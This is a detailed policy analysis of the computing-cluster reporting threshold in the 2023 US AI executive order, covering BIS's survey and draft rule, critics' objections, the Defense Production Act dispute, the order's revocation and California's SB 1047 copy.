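A cluster of 33,700 H100s, which reaches a third of the threshold at 16-bit precision, could train a reportable model in 87 days at 40% utilization, a normal length for a large run, without being reportable itself. Even at 8-bit precision, the cluster would reach only two-thirds of the threshold. To catch every cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, the order would have needed a threshold of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second.

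Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s, about the size of the cluster in the fourth row. The last row is close to Alstott's proposal of 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size would take nearly ten months to reach the same model threshold, while one at the order's cluster threshold would take one month. One guess is that the drafters started from the model threshold and chose a round number for a cluster that could reach it quickly.

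Developers also didn't need 10^26 operations to lead the field. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. A cluster a third as fast as the threshold could perform that many in about 57 days.

In 2024 *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded that the "high reporting threshold" would miss some clusters capable of training frontier AI but would still help to identify the relevant companies. Its own figures support the first point. It estimates that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, and a cluster of that size is well below the threshold at 16 bits. That estimate is also high. Based on the H100's peak 16-bit speed, with the same utilization and duration, about 38,000 chips would be enough, and they would fall below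 the threshold at 8 bits too.

The claim about companies was too optimistic for the period when the order was in force. In October 2023 probably no site was fast enough to meet the threshold. The duty also covered clusters still in development, so some firms would have had to report before their sites opened. Even so, the sites known to have passed the threshold by January 2025 had at most four owners, and the named owners did not include Meta or Amazon. By mid-2026 the threshold would have covered almost every large American owner of AI hardware, but the duty to report no longer existed.

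### Too high, too low, or too fixed

In online discussions that week, some people who worry about AI risk argued that the order's model threshold was far too high for a rule that required only information. They reasoned that reporting a training run to the government would be a small burden for a developer, so the rule should have covered models that already existed. The same reasoning applies to clusters. A threshold of 3 × 10^19 would have closed most of the gap with the model threshold and still applied only to hardware worth roughly a billion dollars or more. But a lower threshold would have covered more companies at once and probably met more resistance, and a first attempt at reporting could reasonably start with the largest sites.

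Much lower thresholds suit a government that is enforcing a ban on large training runs. The 2025 plan to register every cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 6,300 times lower than the order's, also calls for a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. To enforce that ban, a government has to find small clusters because people will use them to evade it, but it can ignore them if it only wants to know who leads the industry.

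Other critics had the opposite fear, that a fixed number would soon cover far too much. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), collected several versions of this objection. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and the Nvidia scientist Jim Fan both warned that a pocket watch would eventually have the power of today's supercomputers. Ng expected small companies without large legal departments to reach the model threshold, and reporting duties to grow heavier over time. The investor Paul Graham thought the approach would lead the government to regulate private individuals' computing "at an exponential rate". Suhail, the founder of Playground AI, predicted that a phone would one day match all the accelerators in Microsoft's cloud.

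A pocket watch is a long way from meeting the cluster threshold. Nvidia's fastest chip became about four times as fast at 16-bit operations in the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin. If that pace continued, a single accelerator would reach 10^20 operations per second in the 2050s, and it would still be a hot, expensive chip in a server. The realistic worry is data centers, since the number of sites above the threshold has already grown quickly.

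The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the model threshold by asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Its developer would have had to file a report, but the order didn't forbid training it. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, which quotes Horowitz, mistakenly describes 10^26 as a number of calculations "each second", when the threshold counted the total used in training. A rate of 10^26 per second would be a million times the order's cluster threshold.

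Mowshowitz answered the fears about growth by pointing out that algorithms improve as well. Training with 10^26 operations produces a more capable model each year, so officials worried about dangerous models might have to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler give the same reason for lowering a threshold, and several for raising one. Officials might learn that models of a given size are harmless, society might get better at coping with misuse, or cheaper computing might push small firms over the threshold when they can't easily afford to comply.

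The two pressures on the threshold are large and opposite. MIRI cites research that found the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a cluster threshold that tracked a fixed level of capability would have fallen from 10^20 in October 2023 to about 4 × 10^18 by December 2026, the 16-bit speed of 4,000 H100s. A threshold that kept pace with the fastest site, which Epoch AI estimates grows 3.3-fold a year, would have risen to about 4 × 10^21, the speed of 4 million H100s, which no known site has reached. Both figures are rough because they extrapolate past trends over three years. But they differ by a factor of about a thousand, so whether 10^20 is now too high or too low depends on whether the government wants to find everyone who could build a model of a certain capability or only the leaders.

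### Should performance have been the trigger?

Some critics thought computing power was the wrong way to decide who must report. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, supported collecting information about the AI industry but argued that some models trained with a lot of computing pose little threat, while smaller models that perform better could be far more dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance that would change as AI did. Performance thresholds would also have matched draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, that assessed the risk of misuse by looking at what a model can do.

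The Center did not name a test or a passing score, and choosing them was the hard part. When the order came out, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall that experts didn't know how to define which models were dangerous enough to cover. The order used computing power as a substitute in the meantime.

MIRI submitted a comment at the same stage that addressed the same problem, though not as a direct reply. It agreed that computing power is an imperfect guide to risk, because better algorithms, later refinement, access to outside tools, and more computing while a model runs can all make a model more capable than its training total suggests. MIRI still concluded that the training total was the best measure available and that BIS should keep using it until a better one appeared.

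Heim and Koessler make the strongest case for this position because they explain what the measure is for. A developer can estimate the computing for a run before it starts, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check the figure, whereas performance tests need at least a partly trained model. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using computing power first, to decide which models officials should look at, and then testing those models' abilities to decide what their developers must do. The European Union's AI Act partly combines the two. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but it also lets regulators consider benchmarks and other indicators, as the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains.

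None of this offers a performance trigger for clusters. An empty data center has no abilities to test, and its owner may not know what customers will train there. The Center's comment mentions clusters when it describes the proposed rule, but all its objections concern models. Heim and Koessler also distinguish cluster thresholds from model thresholds, noting that a cluster threshold depends on possession of hardware that can run models as well as train them. The table sorts the main objections by the same distinction.

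| Objection | Force against the model threshold | Force against the cluster definition |
|---|---|---|
| A small model can be more dangerous than a large one | Strong if the threshold decides how a developer must act, weaker if it only triggers a report | Weak, because a list of sites doesn't rate any model |
| Nobody clearly owns some open-source models | Strong | None, because the hardware has an owner |
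| Better algorithms need less computing | Strong | Strong, because a smaller cluster is enough |
| Peak speed differs from real use | None, because the threshold counts operations used | Moderate |
| More computing goes into running models | Strong, because the training total leaves it out | Weak for large sites, because the same machines count whatever they run |

The last objection has become more important since 2024. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that total training compute no longer determines what the best models can do. A developer can get better results from a finished model by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that does much more computation per answer. If that holds, a cluster with 1% of the order's threshold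 speed could do the training in about a month.

Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot be the whole system, and lists the order among the rules that leave out the running of models. That is true of the order's model threshold, but under the cluster definition, a large site built for training stayed reportable if its owner switched it to running models. Hardware also remains worth counting because a company whose models use much more computing time per answer needs more hardware to serve the same number of customers. But the work of running models can be split among many smaller sites more easily than training can, so a definition written today to cover that work would be better based on a company's total capacity than on the speed of a single cluster.

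### The promise of regular updates

The order's remedy for most complaints about its numbers was to have the Secretary of Commerce update them. But section 4.2(b), as printed in the Federal Register, set no date for the first definition and no interval between updates. Section 4.3, by contrast, required agencies to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure within 90 days "and at least annually thereafter".

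BIS never finished its one draft update. The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, 101 days before President Trump revoked the order. A federal agency can easily take longer than that to finish a regulation, so the delay after October was not a serious failing. The ten and a half months before the draft did more harm, because companies had to use a definition that didn't specify precision or measure network speed clearly.

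The draft left the cluster speed at 10^20 and the model threshold at 10^26. That was defensible in September 2024, when sites were only just beginning to reach 10^20 and officials had little experience to base a change on. But BIS also avoided the question of whether the threshold should rise or fall. It wrote in the Federal Register that more companies would be covered as AI advanced, and that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". That implies raising the threshold. Yet BIS said it was collecting the reports to learn which companies had the hardware necessary to develop powerful models. Better algorithms steadily reduce that hardware requirement, so by BIS's own reasoning the threshold should have come down.

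Europe's experience suggests the change of president was only part of the problem. The AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold of 10^25 operations but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues, in a study Ansari cites, recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The original threshold was still in force in September 2026.

An automatic rule would have avoided the wait. For instance, the order could have covered any cluster at least a tenth as fast as the fastest one reported, which would now put the threshold at about 2.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits. But BIS would have had to publish the threshold each year, which would have revealed the fastest cluster's speed even though the law required officials to keep companies' reports confidential. A fixed annual increase would have revealed nothing confidential, but it would have committed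 the government to focusing on the fastest clusters and ignoring the growing number of smaller ones able to train models that had once needed 10^20.

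## How the Commerce Department applied it, and the objections to reporting

Because the order bound only the Secretary of Commerce, companies had no duty to report until the department imposed one. It did so once, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a survey in January 2024. The bureau then drafted a permanent rule, which never took effect. A company that held a large cluster but never received the survey therefore probably had no enforceable duty to report it.

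BIS sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful AI models. Answering was mandatory, although BIS's press release for the later rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the survey a pilot. Around the time the survey went out, the White House announced that companies already had to report on their most powerful models and large clusters. Mayer Brown later concluded that the White House must have meant this survey.

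No public copy of the questionnaire is known. Comments that SIIA sent BIS in October 2024 suggest that the questionnaire asked about benchmark scores, the role of outside evaluators and the idea of pausing development, all of which concern models. No known US site reached 10^20 operations per second, even at 8-bit precision, until August 2024, after the survey, so BIS could at most have learned of plans for large clusters. There is no public evidence that the department ever received a report on a working cluster that met the definition.

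### The proposed rule's procedure

The proposed rule of September 2024 would have replaced the single survey with a regular cycle. As printed in the Federal Register, it had four steps:

1. By 15 January, April, July and October, a company emails BIS a notice of any reportable activity it plans in the next six months.
2. BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
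3. If a notice or answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to fix it. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more.
4. For seven quarters after its last notice of activity, a company with nothing new to report emails BIS to confirm that. It can then stop until it has new activity.

A company that expected to take possession of a finished cluster on 1 December would have first reported it in its July notice, four and a half months ahead, because its April notice would have covered plans only up to 15 October. If a company planned a cluster well in advance, BIS would generally have learned of it three to six months before the company got it.

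The draft contained no penalties of its own. It would have joined BIS's existing *Industrial Base Surveys* regulations, which let BIS subpoena a company that fails to answer and then ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Willful failure to answer is a crime punishable by up to $10,000 in fines, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for the owner of a $2.5 billion cluster, so the meaningful sanctions were the prison term and the court's power to punish contempt.

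These penalties did not fit the new procedure well. The existing regulations punish a person who doesn't answer a survey or other request for information, but a company that never sent its first notice would have received no request. The statute itself covers most such cases, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, makes it a crime to willfully ignore any rule issued under it.

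The duty covered US citizens, permanent residents, people located in the United States, and entities organized under American law, including their foreign branches. A branch is part of the company, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under local law. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that the draft did not mention subsidiaries and infers that it excluded them. If that reading was right, an American company would have had to report a cluster run by its Irish branch, but not an identical one owned by its Irish subsidiary. Large companies commonly hold foreign property through subsidiaries, so the clause on branches might have covered few foreign clusters.

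Steptoe also describes the rule as covering entities located in the United States, but its text covers only entities organized under American law and individuals. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Virginia directly, rather than through an American subsidiary, would not have had to report it.

### Clusters already running

The order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, while the draft regulation applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Because coming into possession is a single event rather than a continuing state, the draft, read literally, did not cover a company whose cluster was complete before the rule took effect.

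BIS probably did not intend this. The agency wrote in its explanatory section that the process was for those who "acquire, develop, or possess" clusters, and that companies which had already developed one would have to submit information. But in the same section it listed only developing a cluster, or intending to, as reportable. Courts normally follow a regulation's text over its explanation when the two conflict, so the owner of an existing cluster would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

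| Cluster | The order | BIS's explanation | The draft regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to open within six months | Reportable while someone is developing it | Reportable | Reportable |
| Finished before the rule took effect | Reportable | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Reported earlier and unchanged | Reportable, at no set interval | A short notice each quarter | Seven notices of no activity, then none |

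The first large clusters would have been missing from the reports. By the time the order ended, about six US sites had passed the threshold at 8-bit precision. If the rule had taken effect that day, their owners could have argued that none of the six was reportable until they expanded it. Some would then have become reportable, since adding chips is a natural meaning of "developing" a cluster. xAI doubled Colossus 1 only four weeks after the order ended.

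Under the draft, BIS could also lose track of clusters it already knew about. In the example above, the company reports in January that it has taken over the cluster and files its seventh notice of no activity 21 months later. After that, it no longer has to report to BIS, even if the cluster runs at full capacity for another five years.

Three trade associations identified part of the problem. SIIA asked whether clusters in continuous use needed further reports, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked the same about clusters a company had already reported. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed that, after a full first report, an owner with no changes need only confirm that the cluster was still operating. That would have kept the government's list current with almost no extra work. BIS had described something similar in its explanation but left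 it out of the regulation.

### Questions that left out the hardware

The draft listed four topics that BIS's questions had to address. Three repeated the order's reporting duties for model developers. The fourth was other information about the safety of models, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. None mentioned a cluster's location or computing power, although the order specifically required owners to report both.

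BIS could still have asked about clusters, because the draft said the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. But the draft made every model question compulsory and left cluster questions to the agency's discretion. A company that only rented out machines would have received questions about red-team tests of models it didn't have, and possibly none about its machines.

MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommended a fifth topic on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters. Besides the inventory of chips, links and uses, it wanted owners to report:

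- planned upgrades and new clusters, with dates and expected capacity
- power use and long-term contracts with electricity suppliers
- the identities of customers buying large amounts of computing, including some below the reporting threshold, who might be splitting up their work to avoid it
- hardware sold or scrapped in the past six months, and who bought it
- security certifications, staff access to the machines, and how the operator logs users' activity
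- how to shut the cluster down in an emergency, and who could order it

MIRI wanted a working shutdown procedure for data center accidents and for stopping dangerous AI development. It cited a fire at a French data center where cutting off the electricity took three hours.

The hardware items would have filled the draft's most obvious gap. A list of chips by type would also have solved the precision problem, because officials could have calculated each cluster's speed at 16 bits or 8 bits themselves. The shutdown items are harder to justify in this rule, since BIS presented its reports as a study of what American industry could supply, and the name of the person who can shut down a facility has little to do with supply.

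### Landlord, operator and customer

One company may own the data center building, another the servers, and a third may rent the computing power. Neither the order nor the draft defined possession, so the companies' lawyers would have had to work out which of them had to report. The table gives the most natural reading of the draft's three verbs.

| Party | What it controls | Must it report the cluster? |
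|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, power and cooling | Probably not, unless it also builds the cluster |
| Operator | Servers and network | Yes |
| Finance company that buys the chips and leases them out | Legal ownership only | Unclear, since it acquires the chips but another company holds them |
| Customer renting a whole cluster for years | Exclusive use | Unclear |
| Customer renting machines by the hour | Temporary access | No |

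The operator is the best choice to report a cluster because it knows which chips the cluster contains and how they are connected. BIS said in its press release that the rule was for AI developers and cloud providers, which supports that reading. At New Carlisle in Indiana, Amazon owns the hardware that Anthropic uses, so Amazon would have reported the cluster. Anthropic would have reported any model it trained there with more than 10^26 operations. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, Oracle would have reported the hardware, and OpenAI would have reported its models.

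Long leases are more difficult because a customer that rents every machine at a site for five years, chooses the software and controls who logs in has most of what people ordinarily mean by possession. Officials could have matched duplicate reports from the customer and the operator by address, but if each had assumed that the other would report, the cluster would have gone unreported. One sentence assigning the duty to whoever controls the hardware would have prevented this.

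If only operators had reported, officials would still not have known who was training what. Chaudhry wanted data centers to list their chips, developers to name the hardware behind each large training run, and chip-makers to report large sales, so that officials could check each source against the others. This is a better design than relying on operators alone, though it would have extended the rule to many sales that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

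Operators could not have used confidentiality agreements to avoid identifying customers, because under BIS's survey regulations the duty to answer overrides any private agreement. The same regulations let BIS excuse a person that has been in business for less than a year, which may have left a loophole. Owners often create a new company for each data center, and such a company could have asked to be excused during its first year, though BIS could have refused.

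### How much work would it be?

BIS estimated that complying with the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber each divided that by BIS's upper figure of 15 companies, got about 333 hours per company, and said it was too low. CCIA wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, but none of the three offered its own estimate.

The Chamber also misread the estimate when it called 333 hours the maximum BIS expected for each company. That figure is the lowest average, because it divides the total hours by 15, the highest number of companies in BIS's range. Dividing the same total among five companies gives 1,000 hours each.

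The associations were probably right that 333 hours a year was low for a company that trains frontier models. The Chamber said many staff would have to contribute, including those who run the computing infrastructure, build and test models, forecast customers' needs and give legal advice. Together they would have had about 83 hours for each quarterly round, including time to answer BIS's follow-up questions.

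Even so, the burden was small for companies of this size. If BIS's estimate was ten times too low and an hour of staff time costs $200, each company would spend 3,330 hours and about $670,000 a year, less than 0.03% of the price of a $2.5 billion cluster. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but a start-up with that much hardware can afford a compliance officer. Most of the work on the Chamber's list also came from the questions about models. Reporting a cluster's address, chips and network should take an owner a few days at most.

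A more practical dispute was over how often reports should be due. The Chamber asked for annual reports, and CCIA and SIIA for annual or half-yearly ones. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and pointed out that BIS would have to read everything it collected. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Anthropic asked for half-yearly reports and more time to answer.

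The right reporting interval depends on how far ahead each notice looks. If companies reported their plans for the next six months twice a year, BIS would have between zero and six months' warning of a new cluster. If they reported only once a year, BIS would learn of a cluster acquired in the uncovered half of the year only afterward, up to six months late. MIRI supported quarterly notices and thought reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It also wanted companies to report unexpected large training runs promptly, perhaps within a business week, so that they could not gain by starting a risky run just after a deadline.

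That concern applies more to models than to clusters. A developer can decide on a training run in days, but the owner of a large cluster has to arrange power, a building and tens of thousands of chips long before it opens. An annual cluster report covering plans for the next 18 months would have given BIS six to 18 months' warning, compared with three to six months under the draft, with a quarter of the paperwork. BIS used one schedule for both duties, so cluster owners would have had to report as often as model developers.

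Some critics agreed with Morrison Foerster that companies might deliberately stay below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this point to a House subcommittee in March 2024, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024). Companies could do this if reporting led to tighter regulation later, but the rapid growth in the number of large sites during 2024 shows no sign of it.

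### Would the list become a target?

Three weeks after Biden signed the order, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published John Villasenor's *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023). Villasenor argued that a government database of cluster locations and computing power would give a foreign adversary a "target list" for a large cyberattack, and that a second database, on how companies protected their model weights, would help thieves plan how to steal the weights.

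Villasenor doubted that the government could keep either one safe. In the mid-2010s a foreign state reportedly stole records on tens of millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that holds federal employees' files. In November 2023 Maine disclosed that an attack on a state system had exposed the data of about 1.3 million people, in a state with fewer than 1.4 million residents. He advised the Commerce Department to assume that hackers would steal whatever it collected, and therefore to ask only for very general information.

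Villasenor was worried about hackers, and the usual reply, that the law kept the reports confidential, does not address that concern. BIS promised to treat everything submitted under the rule as confidential, and an official who willfully disclosed a report faced the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully withheld one. These measures protect against a careless or disloyal official, but a $10,000 fine would not deter hackers.

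The confidentiality provisions better addressed another fear, that competitors or journalists might obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. CCIA and the Chamber asked BIS for an explicit exemption, and SIIA asked whether there would be one. The act already exempts confidential commercial information and information that another statute protects, so the reports would probably have been protected from disclosure, and BIS could have settled the matter by saying so in one sentence.

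BIS made the security objection stronger by choosing email for the notices. SIIA explained that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email gives little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. It preferred an online portal like the one that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs for software suppliers. At the March 2024 hearing, Representative Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's own email the year before. Mace also said, incorrectly, that the order required companies to hand over their secrets "on a daily basis"; by then BIS had sent only one survey.

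The draft required email only for the notices and the confirmations of no activity. BIS would have specified how to submit the detailed answers, and could have used its existing electronic system for industrial surveys. But even a short notice could reveal an unannounced data center six months early, so the associations' complaint was fair.

A stolen list's value to an attacker would depend on its contents. Very large data centers are hard to hide, and Epoch AI has found dozens from public sources and publishes estimates of their capacity. A government list with only addresses and total speeds would therefore have given a foreign intelligence service little new information, except about sites still being planned. Access rules, network layouts and shutdown procedures would have been much more useful. MIRI wanted BIS to collect those details, but warned that a leak would be a serious liability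 for data centers. It proposed tiers of secrecy, with the strictest protection for cybersecurity details and the location of model weights.

For clusters, Villasenor's advice was compatible with BIS's stated purpose. To learn how many companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, officials would have needed only the state and rounded capacity of each site. The order did require companies to report each cluster's location, but it did not specify how exact the location had to be.

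### Could the government demand these reports?

The most prominent objection was that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the reports. Republican politicians began raising it within weeks. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). He had invoked it to get information from AI companies but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor plants.

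Twenty Republican state attorneys general wrote to Raimondo two months later. They argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology, according to a summary by the Utah Attorney General, who led the letter. Witnesses at the March hearing agreed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order turned a law meant to encourage production into one that would hold some of it back, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order in his opening statement as balancing innovation with equity but did not address the Act.

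The states' argument overlooks section 705, the part of the Act that BIS relied on, which concerns information rather than production. It lets the president require reports from "any person" as needed to administer the Act, and since 2003 it has expressly included studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The president doesn't have to order production first or have a contract with the company.

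The Act still requires a connection to national defense, which Morrison Foerster identified as the open question soon after Biden signed the order. The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security, space, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS argued in the Federal Register that weapons, signals intelligence and cybersecurity products already depended on AI. In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte objected to Raimondo that AI companies had nothing to do with military supply chains. She conceded that AI was "not tanks and missiles" but named it, along with data centers, semiconductors and drones, as the relevant technology today.

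Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the libertarian group that became the rule's main legal opponent, replied in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) that the Defense Production Act exists to fix shortages, and that there was no shortage of AI. This is a weak argument against collecting information, because the government can't know whether an industry has enough capacity without asking. BIS gave that reason for the reports.

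The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) also argued in its comment on the rule that the Act is an emergency law and AI is not an emergency. Mace had made a related point at the hearing, that if AI was an emergency it was a permanent one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". But section 705 doesn't require an emergency. Bullock notes that President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that using it to collect industrial data in peacetime would be intrusive, a complaint that makes sense only if the law allowed it. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for purposes unrelated to military production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The Act does have a sunset, but Congress had reauthorized it 53 times by late 2023, by Morrison Foerster's count, so the sunset has restrained presidents very little.

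The permanence of the reporting requirement is a more serious problem. BIS had mostly used section 705 for single studies that ended in a published assessment, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The proposed rule would have required reports indefinitely, with questions that changed over time. Bullock answers that nothing in the Act forbids a continuing survey, and he is right about the text.

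But the Act also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials define the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry before they use the power. BIS's own regulations apply the same requirement to each survey it sends. A rule under which BIS "may not be limited to" its listed topics is in tension with that requirement, and a court could have told BIS to define its questions more narrowly. Bullock reports that OpenAI asked for similar limits, including standardized questions relevant to national security and a promise to use the answers only for the purpose stated in the order.

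The requirement to report computing clusters was easier to defend legally than the rule's questions about safety testing. BIS's surveys have always counted an industry's productive equipment, and a list of computing clusters resembles its recent survey of the semiconductor industry. Asking a company how it tests a commercial chatbot for dangerous behavior is further from what those surveys have covered. A judge who accepted the critics' view of the safety questions could still have upheld the request for each cluster's location and capacity.

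The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. Explicit authorization would have ended the argument over whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement and made the requirement harder for the next president to remove.

The party lines later shifted. *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), from the foundation's sister organization Americans for Prosperity, welcomed President Trump's revocation of the order and again called Biden's use of the Act an abuse of emergency power. Under Trump, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic remove safeguards from its models if it rejected the Pentagon's terms, a much greater demand than a quarterly report. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement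 on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, two Democratic senators objected that Congress had passed the law to mobilize resources for emergencies and national security.

No court is known to have ruled on the reporting duty. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the rule could sue, and the leading AI developers that commented asked only for changes to its details. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so they had little to gain from suing the department that also controlled their chip exports. In October 2024, Bullock thought BIS would probably adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it.

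## Revocation, copies and successors

The next administration revoked the order on its first day, and no US rule now requires owners to report a computing cluster because of its capacity. BIS never finished its draft replacement. Later laws and orders deal with AI developers, exported chips or permits for new data centers.

### Which order ended the duty

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list. The preamble criticizes diversity programs, border and climate policy, and inflation, but gives no reason related to AI.

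Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, but many accounts credit the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed three days later. Section 5 of the later order shows that this is wrong, because it refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The mistake is easy to make, since the order's opening section says "this order revokes certain existing AI policies" but doesn't name any. The White House made the same mistake in a December 2025 order, which the Federal Register printed as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But Trump had told the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that Executive Order 14148 revoked the order, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The notes to the US Code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, also credit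 Executive Order 14148 and cite the exact item in that order.

Both orders also required a review of earlier actions. The first directed the heads of two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The second, which covered only AI, directed three presidential advisers to identify actions under the Biden order that might hinder American "AI dominance", and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. If an agency couldn't do that immediately, it had to grant all the exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. No public decision about the cluster rule is known to have come from either review.

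The revocation had little immediate effect on cluster owners, since BIS's one survey was almost a year old and the draft rule was not yet law. If BIS had finished the rule before January, revoking the order would not have repealed the rule, because a final regulation stays in force until the agency removes it. Owners would probably have relied on the exemptions while BIS formally repealed it.

The government's power to ask about clusters also survived, since it comes from the Defense Production Act and BIS's older survey regulations. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* still lists surveys of the industrial base among BIS's functions. BIS could probably send cluster owners a new mandatory questionnaire without a new executive order. Any company that received it would have to answer, whatever the size of its cluster.

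### Two dormant drafts

Federal agencies periodically publish an agenda of the regulations they are working on. Eight months after the revocation, the proposed rule on clusters (number 0694-AJ55) was still on the agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the rule under "Final Rule Stage".

That label is weak evidence that a final rule was coming. It means the next formal step would be a final rule, which is true of any draft that has been through public comment, whether or not the agency wants to finish it. BIS later withdrew another rule listed at the same stage, which covered how to end a type of trade investigation.

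The next agenda came out on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers work expected between November 2025 and October 2026, a period that was two-thirds over by then. The department's statement of priorities lists the three BIS actions the department considered most important: new export rules for AI chips, tariffs on copper products, and looser controls on drone exports. Neither the cluster rule nor the earlier proposal on foreign cloud customers is among them.

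Agenda documents also retain outdated text. The same statement describes the department's public consultation as "consistent with Executive Order 14094", which Trump had revoked along with the AI order. An entry for the cluster rule could have survived in a similar way.

The period ended without a final rule. AGORA marks the rule as not finalized, but its summary relies on a copy from November 2024 and so can't show what happened later. No notice of withdrawal has been found either, so the rule is best described as dormant. BIS would have trouble reviving the draft as it stands, because its stated purpose is to carry out an order that has been revoked, and the public comments on it are more than two years old. A new proposal would be easier to defend in court.

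The other draft was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024 under the number 0694-AJ35. It combined two requirements with different origins. American cloud companies would have had to verify who their foreign customers were, and to report any who trained a large AI model with potential for cyberattacks.

The identity checks go back to an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order isn't on the revocation list, so the instruction to propose identity checks still stands. The reports on AI training came from Biden's order and lost their legal basis when it was revoked. A president could restore them fairly easily, because the cloud provisions were based on emergency powers and, according to Trump's letter to the Speaker, the national emergency over cyberattacks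 declared in 2015 remains in effect.

The cloud draft left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules instead of repeating the order's three tests for a cluster. BIS never issued those rules. The draft is missing from Export Compliance Daily's list of highlights from the 2025 agenda. The list does include an entry with a similar title, on cloud computing products and services, but that entry belongs to a program about technology from foreign adversaries in American supply chains and does not concern the reporting of foreign customers. There is no known final rule or withdrawal notice for the 2024 draft, so it too is best described as dormant.

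### California's copy

The closest copy of the order's definition of "computing cluster" was in SB 1047, a California bill that took most of its version directly from the order. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

| Part of the definition | The order | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition |
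| Network | "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | The same, with "gigabits per second" written out |
| Speed | "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20" | The same, but "of at least 10^20" |
| Operations counted | "integer or floating-point operations per second" | The same |
| Use | "for training AI" | "can be used for training artificial intelligence" |

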